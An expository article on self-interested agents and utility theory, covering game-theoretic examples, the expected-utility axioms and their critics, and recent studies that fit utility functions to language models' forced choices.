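# Self-interested agents in multi-agent systems: how each agent's utility function shapes cooperation and conflict

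## What it means for an agent to be self-interested

A multi-agent system is a set of people, programs or robots that act independently of one another in a shared environment. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a widely used graduate textbook, gives only a loose description of the term as several autonomous entities with different information, different interests, or both. Its opening example is a program that shops online for its owner. The program needs information about its owner's tastes and budget, and some information about the other programs it will meet, such as rival bidders in an auction or a shop's software.

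An agent is self-interested, in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's sense, if it has its own description of which states of the world it likes and acts to try to bring them about. The description can contain anything, including good things happening to others. For example, a relief agency's purchasing program that ranks outcomes purely by how many strangers get a meal is self-interested, because the ranking is its own and it acts on that ranking.

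A self-interested agent need not want to harm others or care only about things that benefit it, as Leyton-Brown notes in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* (2006), lecture slides for the University of British Columbia. The term is broader here than in everyday English. It includes, as special cases, selfish agents, whose rankings of outcomes depend only on what happens to themselves, and hostile agents, which rank outcomes higher because others do worse in them. A hostile agent is not selfish in this sense, because its ranking depends on what happens to others.

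Researchers usually write the ranking down as a utility function, which gives each state of the world a number. The agent prefers the option with the higher number or, where the result is uncertain, the higher expected number. (It takes a theorem, with assumptions that an agent may fail to meet, to show that one number per outcome is enough.)

Almost any purposeful behaviour fits this definition, but it is still informative because it does not require two agents' rankings to agree. In the first years of research on interacting AI programs, researchers assumed this agreement.

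### The benevolent agent and its replacement

Early research on multi-agent systems, then called distributed artificial intelligence, typically split one task among several programs in the hope of finishing it sooner or doing something a single program could not. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed that virtually everyone in the field had assumed that agents' goals were identical or at least did not conflict. They called this the benevolent agent assumption. Under it, agents share data and carry out tasks when other agents ask, so the open problems were how agents could best help one another and how they could avoid interfering with each other when using the same resources.

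It is reasonable to assume that agents share a goal when one designer builds the whole system. Shoham and Leyton-Brown spend their first two chapters on problems where individual preferences play no part, and Leyton-Brown's slides give the example of controlling a team of robots. Such systems are hard because communication is slow and computing power is limited, but the shared goal makes it clear what counts as the best result.

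Problems arise when agents have different owners. Rosenschein and Genesereth give the example of an automated secretary that must schedule a meeting with someone else's secretary while representing its own employer's wishes. They also describe autonomous military vehicles from two allied armies, which share some aims and differ on others, and note that even enemy vehicles might both gain by avoiding a fight for the time being. On their account, the agents' interests conflict only partly, and older methods could not handle partial conflict. They thought such conflict could arise even within a team. Robots building a space station together share an overall goal, but low fuel or a drifting part can bring their separate tasks into conflict.

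Rosenschein's early work replaces the assumption of benevolence with bargaining. Each agent lists the joint moves it would accept, and any move that appears on every list can become a deal that binds them all. Rosenschein later developed this approach with Gilad Zlotkin, chiefly in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), which applies game theory to the rules under which computers from different makers negotiate. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) explicitly reject the older assumption of benevolence. Each of their agents has its own utility function, and the designers build in no measure, explicit or implicit, of what is good for the system as a whole. An agent therefore will not generally accept a worse result for itself just to raise the total for the system. Designers who can no longer give every machine a common goal can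 influence the outcome only through the rules of interaction.

Rasmusson and Janson (1999), in *Agents, self-interest and electronic markets*, argue that separately owned agents will be self-interested because people will build agents that serve them or, if they must choose among ready-made ones, choose those that do. A program that books travel, for example, should look after the traveller and not the airline's profits. If the only agents available serve somebody else at the user's expense, people will use them only for jobs where having no agent would be worse. In another example, you have booked a room in a hotel that is now full, and a stranger says he wants the room more than you do. A cooperative agent of the older type would give up the room, which subsidises the stranger because he no longer has to outbid anyone.

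This is a good argument for loyalty but a weaker one for selfishness. Rasmusson and Janson blur the two when they use "selfish" and "self-interested" almost interchangeably and call it irrational to assume cooperative behaviour. But a traveller who would gladly let a stranger have the room gets poor service from an agent that refuses. Rasmusson and Janson consider the objection that people may be happier for having helped, and reply that without an absolute scale of happiness nobody can say that one person's gain outweighs another's loss. That is a problem for adding up welfare across people, but it doesn't limit what a single client may value.

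The same distinction matters for agents based on large language models, which increasingly deal with outsiders on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose interests the agent is supposed to serve. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes voice agents that already phone restaurants for consumers. The person who answers may want something different from what the principal wants, and may use flattery or false urgency to get it. The agent has to hold its principal's position without becoming so guarded that it refuses the principal's own requests. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) calls such agents "self-interested", and puts "selfishly" in quotation marks when describing how they pursue the goals they have been given, which is apt because those goals are someone else's.

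An agent that acts for someone else (its principal) may pursue an inaccurate version of that person's preferences. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked for about five minutes with the company's model, Claude, about their reading. A Claude agent then negotiated for each of them with the other participants' agents. Participants separately ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It attributed most of the market's shortfall to what the agents did not know about their principals, and less to how they traded. A game-theoretic analysis of a delegated agent's choices should therefore use the ranking the agent acts on, which may differ from its principal's.

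### The TCP user's game

One small example introduces most of the vocabulary for describing how such agents interact. TCP is the protocol that governs how computers send data across the internet. When the network is congested, a correct implementation of TCP slows down until the congestion clears, but a defective one keeps sending at full speed. Shoham and Leyton-Brown suppose that two colleagues are the only people online, and that each picks either a correct implementation (C) or a defective one (D).

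If both pick C, each has an average delay of 1 millisecond. If both pick D, the extra load on the router raises the delay to 3 milliseconds each. If only one picks D, that user has no delay and the other waits 4 milliseconds. Each user's payoff is the negative of his or her own delay. Each cell in the table lists the first user's payoff, then the second user's.

| | Second user: C | Second user: D |
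|---|---|---|
| **First user: C** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **First user: D** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

The table is a game in normal form, which consists of a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and, for each player i, a utility function u_i that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Anything else about the situation, such as who the users are or what they think of each other, matters only through its effect on these numbers.

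If the colleague picks C, the first user gets 0 from D and −1 from C. If the colleague picks D, the first user gets −3 from D and −4 from C. D is better in both cases, so the first user does not need to guess what the colleague will do. An action is strictly dominant if it is better than every alternative whatever the others do. The game is symmetric, so D is strictly dominant for the second user too.

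Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that dominant actions are rare in games that arise naturally. Usually the right choice depends on what the others choose, and for that one needs the idea of a best response. A strategy is a best response for player i if, with the other players' strategies held fixed, no other strategy would give i a higher expected payoff. In symbols, with s_−i standing for the strategies of everyone except i, the strategy s_i* is a best response to s_−i when

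u_i(s_i*, s_−i) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_−i) for every strategy s_i open to player i.

A strategy here may be a single action or a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

Best response alone does not predict how players will act, because a player seldom knows what the others plan to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium in the TCP game is DD. At CC, either user can raise their payoff from −1 to 0 by switching to D. When one user plays C and the other plays D, the one playing C can go from −4 to −3 by switching. At DD, a user who switches alone drops from −3 to −4, so neither gains by switching. Random strategies add no further equilibria, because putting any probability on C lowers a player's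 expected payoff whatever the other does.

The sum of the players' payoffs is an unreliable measure of how good DD is, because utility scales are partly arbitrary. Multiplying one player's numbers by 1,000 leaves that player's preferences unchanged but may change which outcome has the highest total. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the problem to receiving payments in several currencies without knowing the exchange rates. Ten units of currency A and three of B are better than nine of A and three of B, whatever the rates are. Similarly, one outcome Pareto-dominates another if no player is worse off in it and at least one is better off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome Pareto-dominates it.

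CC Pareto-dominates DD because it raises both users' payoffs from −3 to −1. The other three outcomes are all efficient. In the two lopsided ones, any change would hurt the user who has no delay. Self-interested play therefore leads to DD, the only outcome that both users could improve on together, even though neither has made a mistake.

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with network users in place of the two suspects. The same problem arises whenever c > a > d > b, where a is each player's payoff when both play C, d is each player's payoff when both play D, c is the payoff to a lone D player, and b is the payoff to the C player who faces one. Changing −4 to −5, or adding 100 to every payoff, therefore makes no difference. Letting the two users talk first doesn't help in a single round, because each can promise to install the correct version and still gain by installing the other. Versions with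 many players, such as the use of a common resource, belong to the wider family of social dilemmas.

### Common, opposed and mixed interests

The branch of game theory that studies such tables is called "noncooperative", a name that Shoham and Leyton-Brown admit is misleading. The name refers to the theory's use of the individual as its unit, and the individuals' interests may agree completely. Similarly, agents in the systems that Leyton-Brown's slides class as competitive may have different utility functions or the same one.

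In a common-payoff game, the players' interests are the same because every player gets an equal payoff in every outcome. For example, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each has to pick a side of the road.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching choices are equilibria and Pareto efficient. The drivers' interests do not conflict, but their utility functions do not determine which side to take, so two well-meaning drivers can still collide.

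Constant-sum games are at the opposite end. Two players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so whatever one gains the other loses. Adding a constant to a player's utility doesn't change that player's preferences, so theorists usually set the total to zero and call these games zero-sum. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin. The first player takes both coins if the sides match, and the second takes them if they differ.

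| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, one player would rather have chosen differently, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads at random half the time. A penalty kick in football has roughly this structure, with the kicker trying to mismatch the goalkeeper. Pareto efficiency gives no guidance because every outcome of a zero-sum game is efficient. Calling a game zero-sum is informative only when there are two players, since any game can be made zero-sum by adding an idle player whose payoff offsets the sum of the others' payoffs.

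Any game between pure common interest and pure conflict is a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The textbook example is Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple chooses between two films. Both would much rather go together than apart, but the wife (rows) prefers the first film and the husband (columns) prefers the second.

| | First film | Second film |
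|---|---|---|
| **First film** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Second film** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going together to either film is an equilibrium, but the players disagree about which film they should see. The TCP game is also mixed-motive, because both users prefer CC to DD, but each would most like to be the only one with the defective version.

A recent survey, *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sorts systems of language-model agents into the same three classes and places most realistic environments in the mixed one. Its formula for mixed motives differs from the textbook's idea. Each agent's utility balances a private payoff against a shared team payoff, and a parameter represents the agent's degree of "self-interest", which here means something closer to selfishness. Agents can have utilities of that form, but a game can be mixed-motive without them, as with the two TCP users,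 who care only about their own delay. Whether a game is mixed-motive depends on how the agents' utility functions compare with each other, so it can't be determined from one agent's utility function alone.

### Same consequences, different games

The rules and the physical facts determine what can happen in an encounter, while the agents' utility functions determine which game it is. An example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein shows the difference, although they use it to illustrate the side effects of actions. A couple owns one car. On a weekday both want to drive to work, so if the wife takes the car she spoils her husband's plan. At the weekend he wants to do carpentry in the garage where the car is parked, and she wants to drive to a baseball game, so she helps him by taking the car. She takes the car in both cases, but whether this hurts or helps him depends on what he wants.

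The TCP game allows the same exercise with numbers. The four possible pairs of delays stay the same, and only what the two users care about changes. In the third column of the table, each user wants to minimize their own delay, as before. In the fourth, each wants to minimize the total delay of both. In the last, the users are rivals, and each one's utility is the other's delay minus their own.

| Choices | Delays (ms) | Own delay | Total delay | Rivalry |
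|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| C, D | 4, 0 | −4, 0 | −4, −4 | −4, 4 |
| D, C | 0, 4 | 0, −4 | −4, −4 | 4, −4 |
| D, D | 3, 3 | −3, −3 | −6, −6 | 0, 0 |

The third column is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The fourth is a common-payoff game in which C is strictly dominant, so both users install the correct version without agreement or enforcement. The last is a zero-sum game in which D is strictly dominant, so both rivals choose D, as do the users who care only about their own delay.

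All six users are self-interested by the textbook definition, but only the pair in the third column is selfish. A network operator who sees two defective implementations running cannot tell whether the users are indifferent to each other or rivals. The operator could find out by offering them a binding agreement to switch to the correct version. Users who care only about their own delay would each gain 2 by signing, while rivals would have no reason to sign because they score zero either way.

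## How preferences become a utility function

In the TCP game, only the order of each user's payoffs mattered, because one action was better whatever the colleague did. When an agent has no such action and is unsure what others will do, the sizes of the payoffs matter too. Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate this with Alice, who can go to a club or the cinema, or watch a video at home. On her own, she would get a utility of 100 from the club and 50 from either of the other options.

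Meeting her nemesis Bob lowers Alice's utility by 40 at the cinema, where she can try to ignore him, and by 90 at the club, where he pesters her. Her friend Carol makes any outing more fun, so her presence multiplies Alice's utility, after any reduction for Bob, by 1.5. Bob spends 60% of his evenings at the club and Carol spends 25% of hers there. Both spend the rest at the cinema.

| Whom Alice meets | Club: chance | Club: utility | Cinema: chance | Cinema: utility |
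|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 100 | 15% | 50 |
| Carol only | 10% | 150 | 45% | 75 |
| Bob only | 45% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Both | 15% | 15 | 30% | 15 |

Alice's expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, is 51.75 for the club and 46.75 for the cinema. Staying home gives her a certain 50, so she goes to the club, even though Bob is usually there and Carol usually isn't. The margin is small enough that if Bob went to the club 62% of the time, its expected utility would be about 49.7 and she would do better at home.

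Alice is a self-interested agent, so she acts on her own ranking. In this example, her ranking depends on where Bob and Carol are but not on how well their evenings go. An agent could also put weight on other agents' payoffs.

### From a ranking to numbers

Shoham and Leyton-Brown stress that this use of numbers needs justifying. It isn't obvious that one number per outcome can describe preferences over complicated alternatives, or that an agent facing uncertainty should consider only the average and ignore, for example, how widely the results vary.

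An agent that can rank a finite set of options, with ties allowed, can always number them so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. But averages of these numbers are meaningless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. For example, two options numbered 2 and 4 average 3, and two others numbered 0 and 5 average 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of the four options but gives the second pair the higher average.

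In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get numbers that can be averaged. They started from preferences over lotteries, each of which gives several outcomes with stated probabilities. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's version, the agent's preferences must satisfy six axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
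- Substitutability: if the agent is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind which of them a lottery contains.
- Decomposability: only the final probabilities matter, however many draws it takes to produce them.
- Monotonicity: between two lotteries over the same two prizes, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the better prize.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.

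Any agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this theorem.

The textbook proof constructs the function. It assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

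In an example from the encyclopedia, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offered Bangkok or an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, the traveller might choose Bangkok, but might take the gamble if the chance of Cardiff rose to 90%. Repeatedly testing the probability halfway between a rejected gamble and an accepted one closes in on the point where the traveller switches. Monotonicity ensures that there is only one such point, and continuity ensures that the traveller is indifferent there. If the chance of Cardiff at that point is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

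The other axioms explain why expected values are the right thing to compare. Take a lottery with equal chances of Bangkok and Cardiff. By substitutability, the traveller won't mind if the organiser replaces Bangkok with the equivalent lottery, which gives Cardiff with probability 3/4. The final prize is now always Cardiff or Amsterdam, and by decomposability only the overall chance of Cardiff matters. That is ½ × ¾ + ½ × 1 = 7/8, which is also the average of the two prizes' utilities. The same steps work for any lottery that gives outcomes o₁, …, o_k with probabilities p₁, …, p_k:

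u(lottery) = p₁u(o₁) + … + p_k u(o_k).

An agent can have a utility function without maximising its expected wealth. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that most people would prefer a certain $999,999 to an even chance of $2 million or nothing, although the gamble is worth slightly more on average. For these people, the second million adds less utility than the first.

### Why utilities cannot simply be added

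The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. Replacing u with au + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive, changes a lottery's expected utility from E to aE + b, because its probabilities sum to 1. Because a is positive, the lotteries stay in the same order. With a = 4 and b = 1, the traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff become 1, 4 and 5, and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up. Squaring the original utilities keeps the cities in order but lowers Bangkok to 9/16, which would wrongly rank the 3/4 gamble above Bangkok.

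Suppose two travellers have these preferences, and there is one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok. If the first traveller's utilities are 0, 3/4 and 1 and the second's are 1, 4 and 5, the total is 5 (1 + 4) when the first gets Cardiff and 5.75 (3/4 + 5) when the second does. Maximizing the total therefore gives Cardiff to the second traveller. Swapping the two scales would give it to the first, though nobody's preferences have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Cardiff might be one person's dream and only the least bad option for the other, and their choices between lotteries would look the same.

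Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 would produce a definite total, but it would treat someone who finds all three cities about equally pleasant as having as much at stake as someone who dreads Amsterdam. Their choices don't support that assumption, or any other about how to match the scales. Adding up delays in milliseconds or profits in dollars has the same problem, because it assumes that a millisecond or a dollar matters equally to everyone.

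Pareto efficiency is the neutral standard because it needs no common scale for the agents' utilities, but it often doesn't single out one outcome. For example, both ways of handing out the two tickets are Pareto efficient.

### Money pumps and disputed axioms

The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent with intransitive preferences can lose money for nothing. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500 because of the prestige. For the same reason, the candidate prefers the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, but prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays $1,000 more. The candidate holds the contract for the full professorship. A corrupt dean charges $20 to exchange it for the assistant contract, another $20 to exchange that for the associate one, and a third $20 to return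 the original, which leaves the candidate with the same contract and $60 less.

A candidate who knew the dean's plan could stop after the first trade, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The dean first offers to leave the candidate alone with the full professorship for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post in exchange, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post. A candidate who reasons backwards knows they would accept the assistant post at the last step. The second step is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and they would take the associate one. That makes the first step a choice between paying the fee and ending up with the associate post, so the candidate pays, even though refusing all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free.

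This is a strong argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, but it gives little reason to expect real agents to lack them. Gustafsson says the argument doesn't depend on anyone being likely to meet such a dean.

Many presentations replace substitutability, decomposability and monotonicity with a single axiom, independence, under which a component that two lotteries share should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In the encyclopedia's version, which uses 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Yet they also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from 66 tickets in both options. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.34u($2,400) to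 exceed 0.33u($2,500), and the second requires the opposite.

One defence of these choices is that winning nothing is worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain. If that disappointment is part of the outcome, the utility function can give that outcome a lower number, which removes the contradiction.

Critics also object to continuity because it implies that an agent would accept some small risk of death for $10, which many people say they would refuse. But the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, and crossing a road carries a small risk of death.

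### When an agent cannot compare two options

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and developed a parallel theory without it.

Two years later, Aumann (1964) published a correction. One of the theorems was false as stated, but it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger form of continuity replaces the original one.

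*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person might prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. If the two were equally good, adding $10 to one would make the person prefer it, but here it wouldn't.

The traditional defence of completeness, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) quotes, is that "people, in the end, make choices". If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically. Most philosophers, however, take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can choose without having reached one. On this view, forced choices hide the gaps in people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*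 (2025) makes this complaint about the data that developers use to align AI systems, since people comparing two answers generally can't mark them as incomparable.

Gustafsson defends completeness with another money pump. Suppose that you own an apple, can't compare it with an orange, and wouldn't find the comparison any easier if a few cents changed hands. A trader will make up to four offers, stopping when you accept one:

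1. Keep the apple and pay one cent.
2. Keep the apple and pay two cents.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay one cent.

You might accept or refuse the fourth offer. If you are cautious, you accept the third, because doing so avoids the risk of paying a cent for the orange and gives up nothing you prefer to an orange. The second offer is then a choice between an apple less two cents and an orange, and you might choose either. Accepting the first offer avoids the risk of losing two cents, so you accept it and pay one cent, even though you could have kept the apple without paying by refusing all four offers.

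This argument needs more assumptions than the one against cycles, notably that a rational agent will be cautious in this way. Both arguments also assume that each choice depends only on what is still available, not on earlier plans or options already given up. An agent that plans to refuse every offer and keeps to that plan loses nothing. Gustafsson rejects this kind of resolute choice, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a reply by Petersen (2023), who proposes a choice rule that lets agents with incomplete preferences avoid money pumps. The case for completeness is therefore weaker than the case for transitivity.

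Theorists can represent an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected value. Oddly, such an agent can prefer a gamble to a sure option without preferring any of the gamble's prizes to that option. Suppose one function counts apples and another counts oranges, and the agent can either take one apple and one orange or toss a coin for three apples or three oranges. It prefers neither prize to the mixed pair, because neither has more of both fruits, but it prefers the toss, which gives an average of 1.5 of each. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences that satisfy independence must conflict with a plausible principle that rules out such cases. Sets of utility functions also cannot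 represent cyclic preferences, which *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found alongside incompleteness in data on people's choices.

### Whether every choice counts as self-interest

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticised defining a person's preferences by what the person chooses and then defining utility as a measure of those preferences. Under these definitions, anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. We therefore learn nothing about people's motives from the claim that they pursue their own interests.

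Sen also thought economists relied too heavily on a single ranking, using it to describe a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices, which can all differ. He was especially interested in commitment, which *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016) explains as a reason for acting that is independent of what the person gains or loses by it. In Sen's phrase, commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". For example, someone may keep a promise to help a colleague move house, even though staying at home would be more pleasant and breaking the promise would cause no guilt.

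The standard reply is that utility only represents choice. If the person reliably keeps promises even when doing so leaves them worse off, the utility function assigns a higher number to keeping them than to breaking them, whatever the motive. This defends the theorem against Sen's objection, because none of the axioms involves welfare. But it also means giving up the textbook's description of utility as a level of happiness, and any inference that agents are better off because they got what they chose.

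Anyone who gives this reply must still show that the theory rules out some choices. Paul Samuelson, whose work Sen was criticising, argued that it does, because observers could catch people choosing inconsistently. Sen agreed that consistency has "surprising cutting power", but he doubted that anyone could easily test it. Someone who picks fish on Monday and meat on Tuesday may like variety, or may have changed their mind.

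Deciding when two outcomes count as the same is also difficult. Adding disappointment to the outcome made the Allais choices consistent with expected utility, and similar additions could do the same for any other choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that, without restrictions, a utility function can fit a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges by assigning a value of one to exactly that sequence. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. For an empirical test, researchers need only fix the list of outcomes before they observe the choices.

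Sen's practical worries are less serious for software, because researchers can restart a program from the same state before each question. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

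## How well utility functions describe today's AI agents

Tests like these leave open what counts as an AI agent's utility function. There are at least four candidates:

- A programmed reward is a formula that designers write for a system to maximise, such as a score for how clean a robot leaves a room.
- A goal stated in a prompt is an instruction in words, such as a request to book the cheapest flight.
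- A model of a user's preferences is the agent's estimate of what its principal wants, like the book rankings in Project Swap.
- Dispositions left by training are a system's tendencies to choose some things over others when nobody has told it what to want.

An AI agent's training rewards, instructions, habits and estimates of what its user wants can conflict. Suppose developers trained a travel assistant with rewards for answers that human raters liked. Its prompt tells it to find the cheapest flight, it estimates that its user hates early departures, and it tends to pick the first option it reads. Each of these four influences could rank the same flights differently.

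### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

The best-known evidence concerns the dispositions that models acquire in training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models (18 open and five proprietary) on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt described two outcomes, and the model had to indicate which it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B".

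The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first. A model that always answers "A" ends up at 50–50 and counts as indifferent. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, but the method needs only about 9,000 of them. It focuses on pairs that have had few comparisons and whose estimated utilities are still close.

Because a model's answers vary, one fixed number per outcome cannot reproduce them. The researchers used a statistical model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one question to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

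P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the same difference in means gives only 69%. Fitting consists of finding the means and variances that best match the observed frequencies.

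A utility function that fits an agent well should predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues predicted 92.0% of these correctly, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random. For the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples showed cyclic preferences. The fit improved with what the researchers call scale, which their charts measure by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rather than by model size.

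The fitted numbers reflect how often a model changes its answer, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's came from choices between gambles, so averages of the fitted numbers may not be meaningful. The researchers therefore offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility they fitted to each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores. The same was true for uncertain events without stated probabilities, such as one party winning an election.

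Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to outcomes that differed only in quantity and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version also stayed similar across seven languages, and when the questions were misspelled, had different option labels, or followed long stretches of software code.

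A newer model gives similar results in a narrower field. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had GPT-5.1 compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. GPT-5.1's preferences were transitive in 99.78% of the triples tested, and a Thurstonian model matched 92.79% of its choices. Some of these comparisons were probably easy, since a third of the scenarios deliberately contradict a principle of good teaching.

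### Whether the ranking survives a different question

Philosophers have long objected that a utility function is so easy to fit to a fixed list of choices that a good fit shows little. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) apply this objection to the forced-choice results. They also measure dispositions left by training, but they change the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

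They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks by people and GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. Each model then compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement as it improved. A curve passes if it never falls.

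On average, 59.5% of curves passed. Pass rates across the 16 configurations ranged from 10.1% for a GLM-4.5 model that had only been through the first stage of training to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Some models count twice because they ran with reasoning on and off. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but when they compared those steps with other statements, their choices were often inconsistent with that order.

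The pass rate makes the models look more erratic than they are, because a single dip fails the whole curve. If dips occurred independently, a dip in about one step in twelve would be enough to produce the average pass rate of 59.5%. But the measure is lenient about completely flat curves, which pass. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend, at 58%.

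Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger models. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, whether or not the models could reason first. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 and raised the full model's pass rate from 41.3% to 58.6%. With reasoning, however, GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

A model's estimates of someone else's preferences can also be inconsistent when the question changes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In one kind of question, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In another, they showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

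A model's estimates of a person's preferences should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the airlines charge $300 and $350. The traveller would gain $100 from the first flight and $150 from the second, so the second could cost $50 more before the traveller became indifferent between them. If the model's direct estimate of that increase is $120, no single set of values fits all three estimates. This calculation assumes that utility is an item's value minus its price, so a dollar is worth the same however much the person has already spent.

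Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. For each of nine combinations of a product and a description of the person, the researchers looked for the item values that best matched the average answers, allowing each item to have any value. For five models, no set of values could reproduce the answers in any of the nine combinations, and the same was true for Qwen 3.6 27B in four of them.

The typical error from the best-fitting values was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. The hotel test used only three rooms at three prices, so hotels may not be inherently harder. Ford and colleagues also checked 48 pairs of offers one at a time. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question differed reliably for 42–88% of the pairs and clearly favoured opposite offers for one to six pairs. A shopping agent could therefore buy a different flight depending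 on how its designer phrased the question.

The study does not include a human comparison, and what people say they would pay also depends on how the question is asked. The study therefore cannot show whether a model's estimates are less consistent than the person's own answers would be.

### Whether the ranking affects behaviour

A ranking that predicts a model's answers to "A or B?" questions may not predict its other behavior. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking also predicts answers to open questions, but the models were only stating choices, not acting on them.

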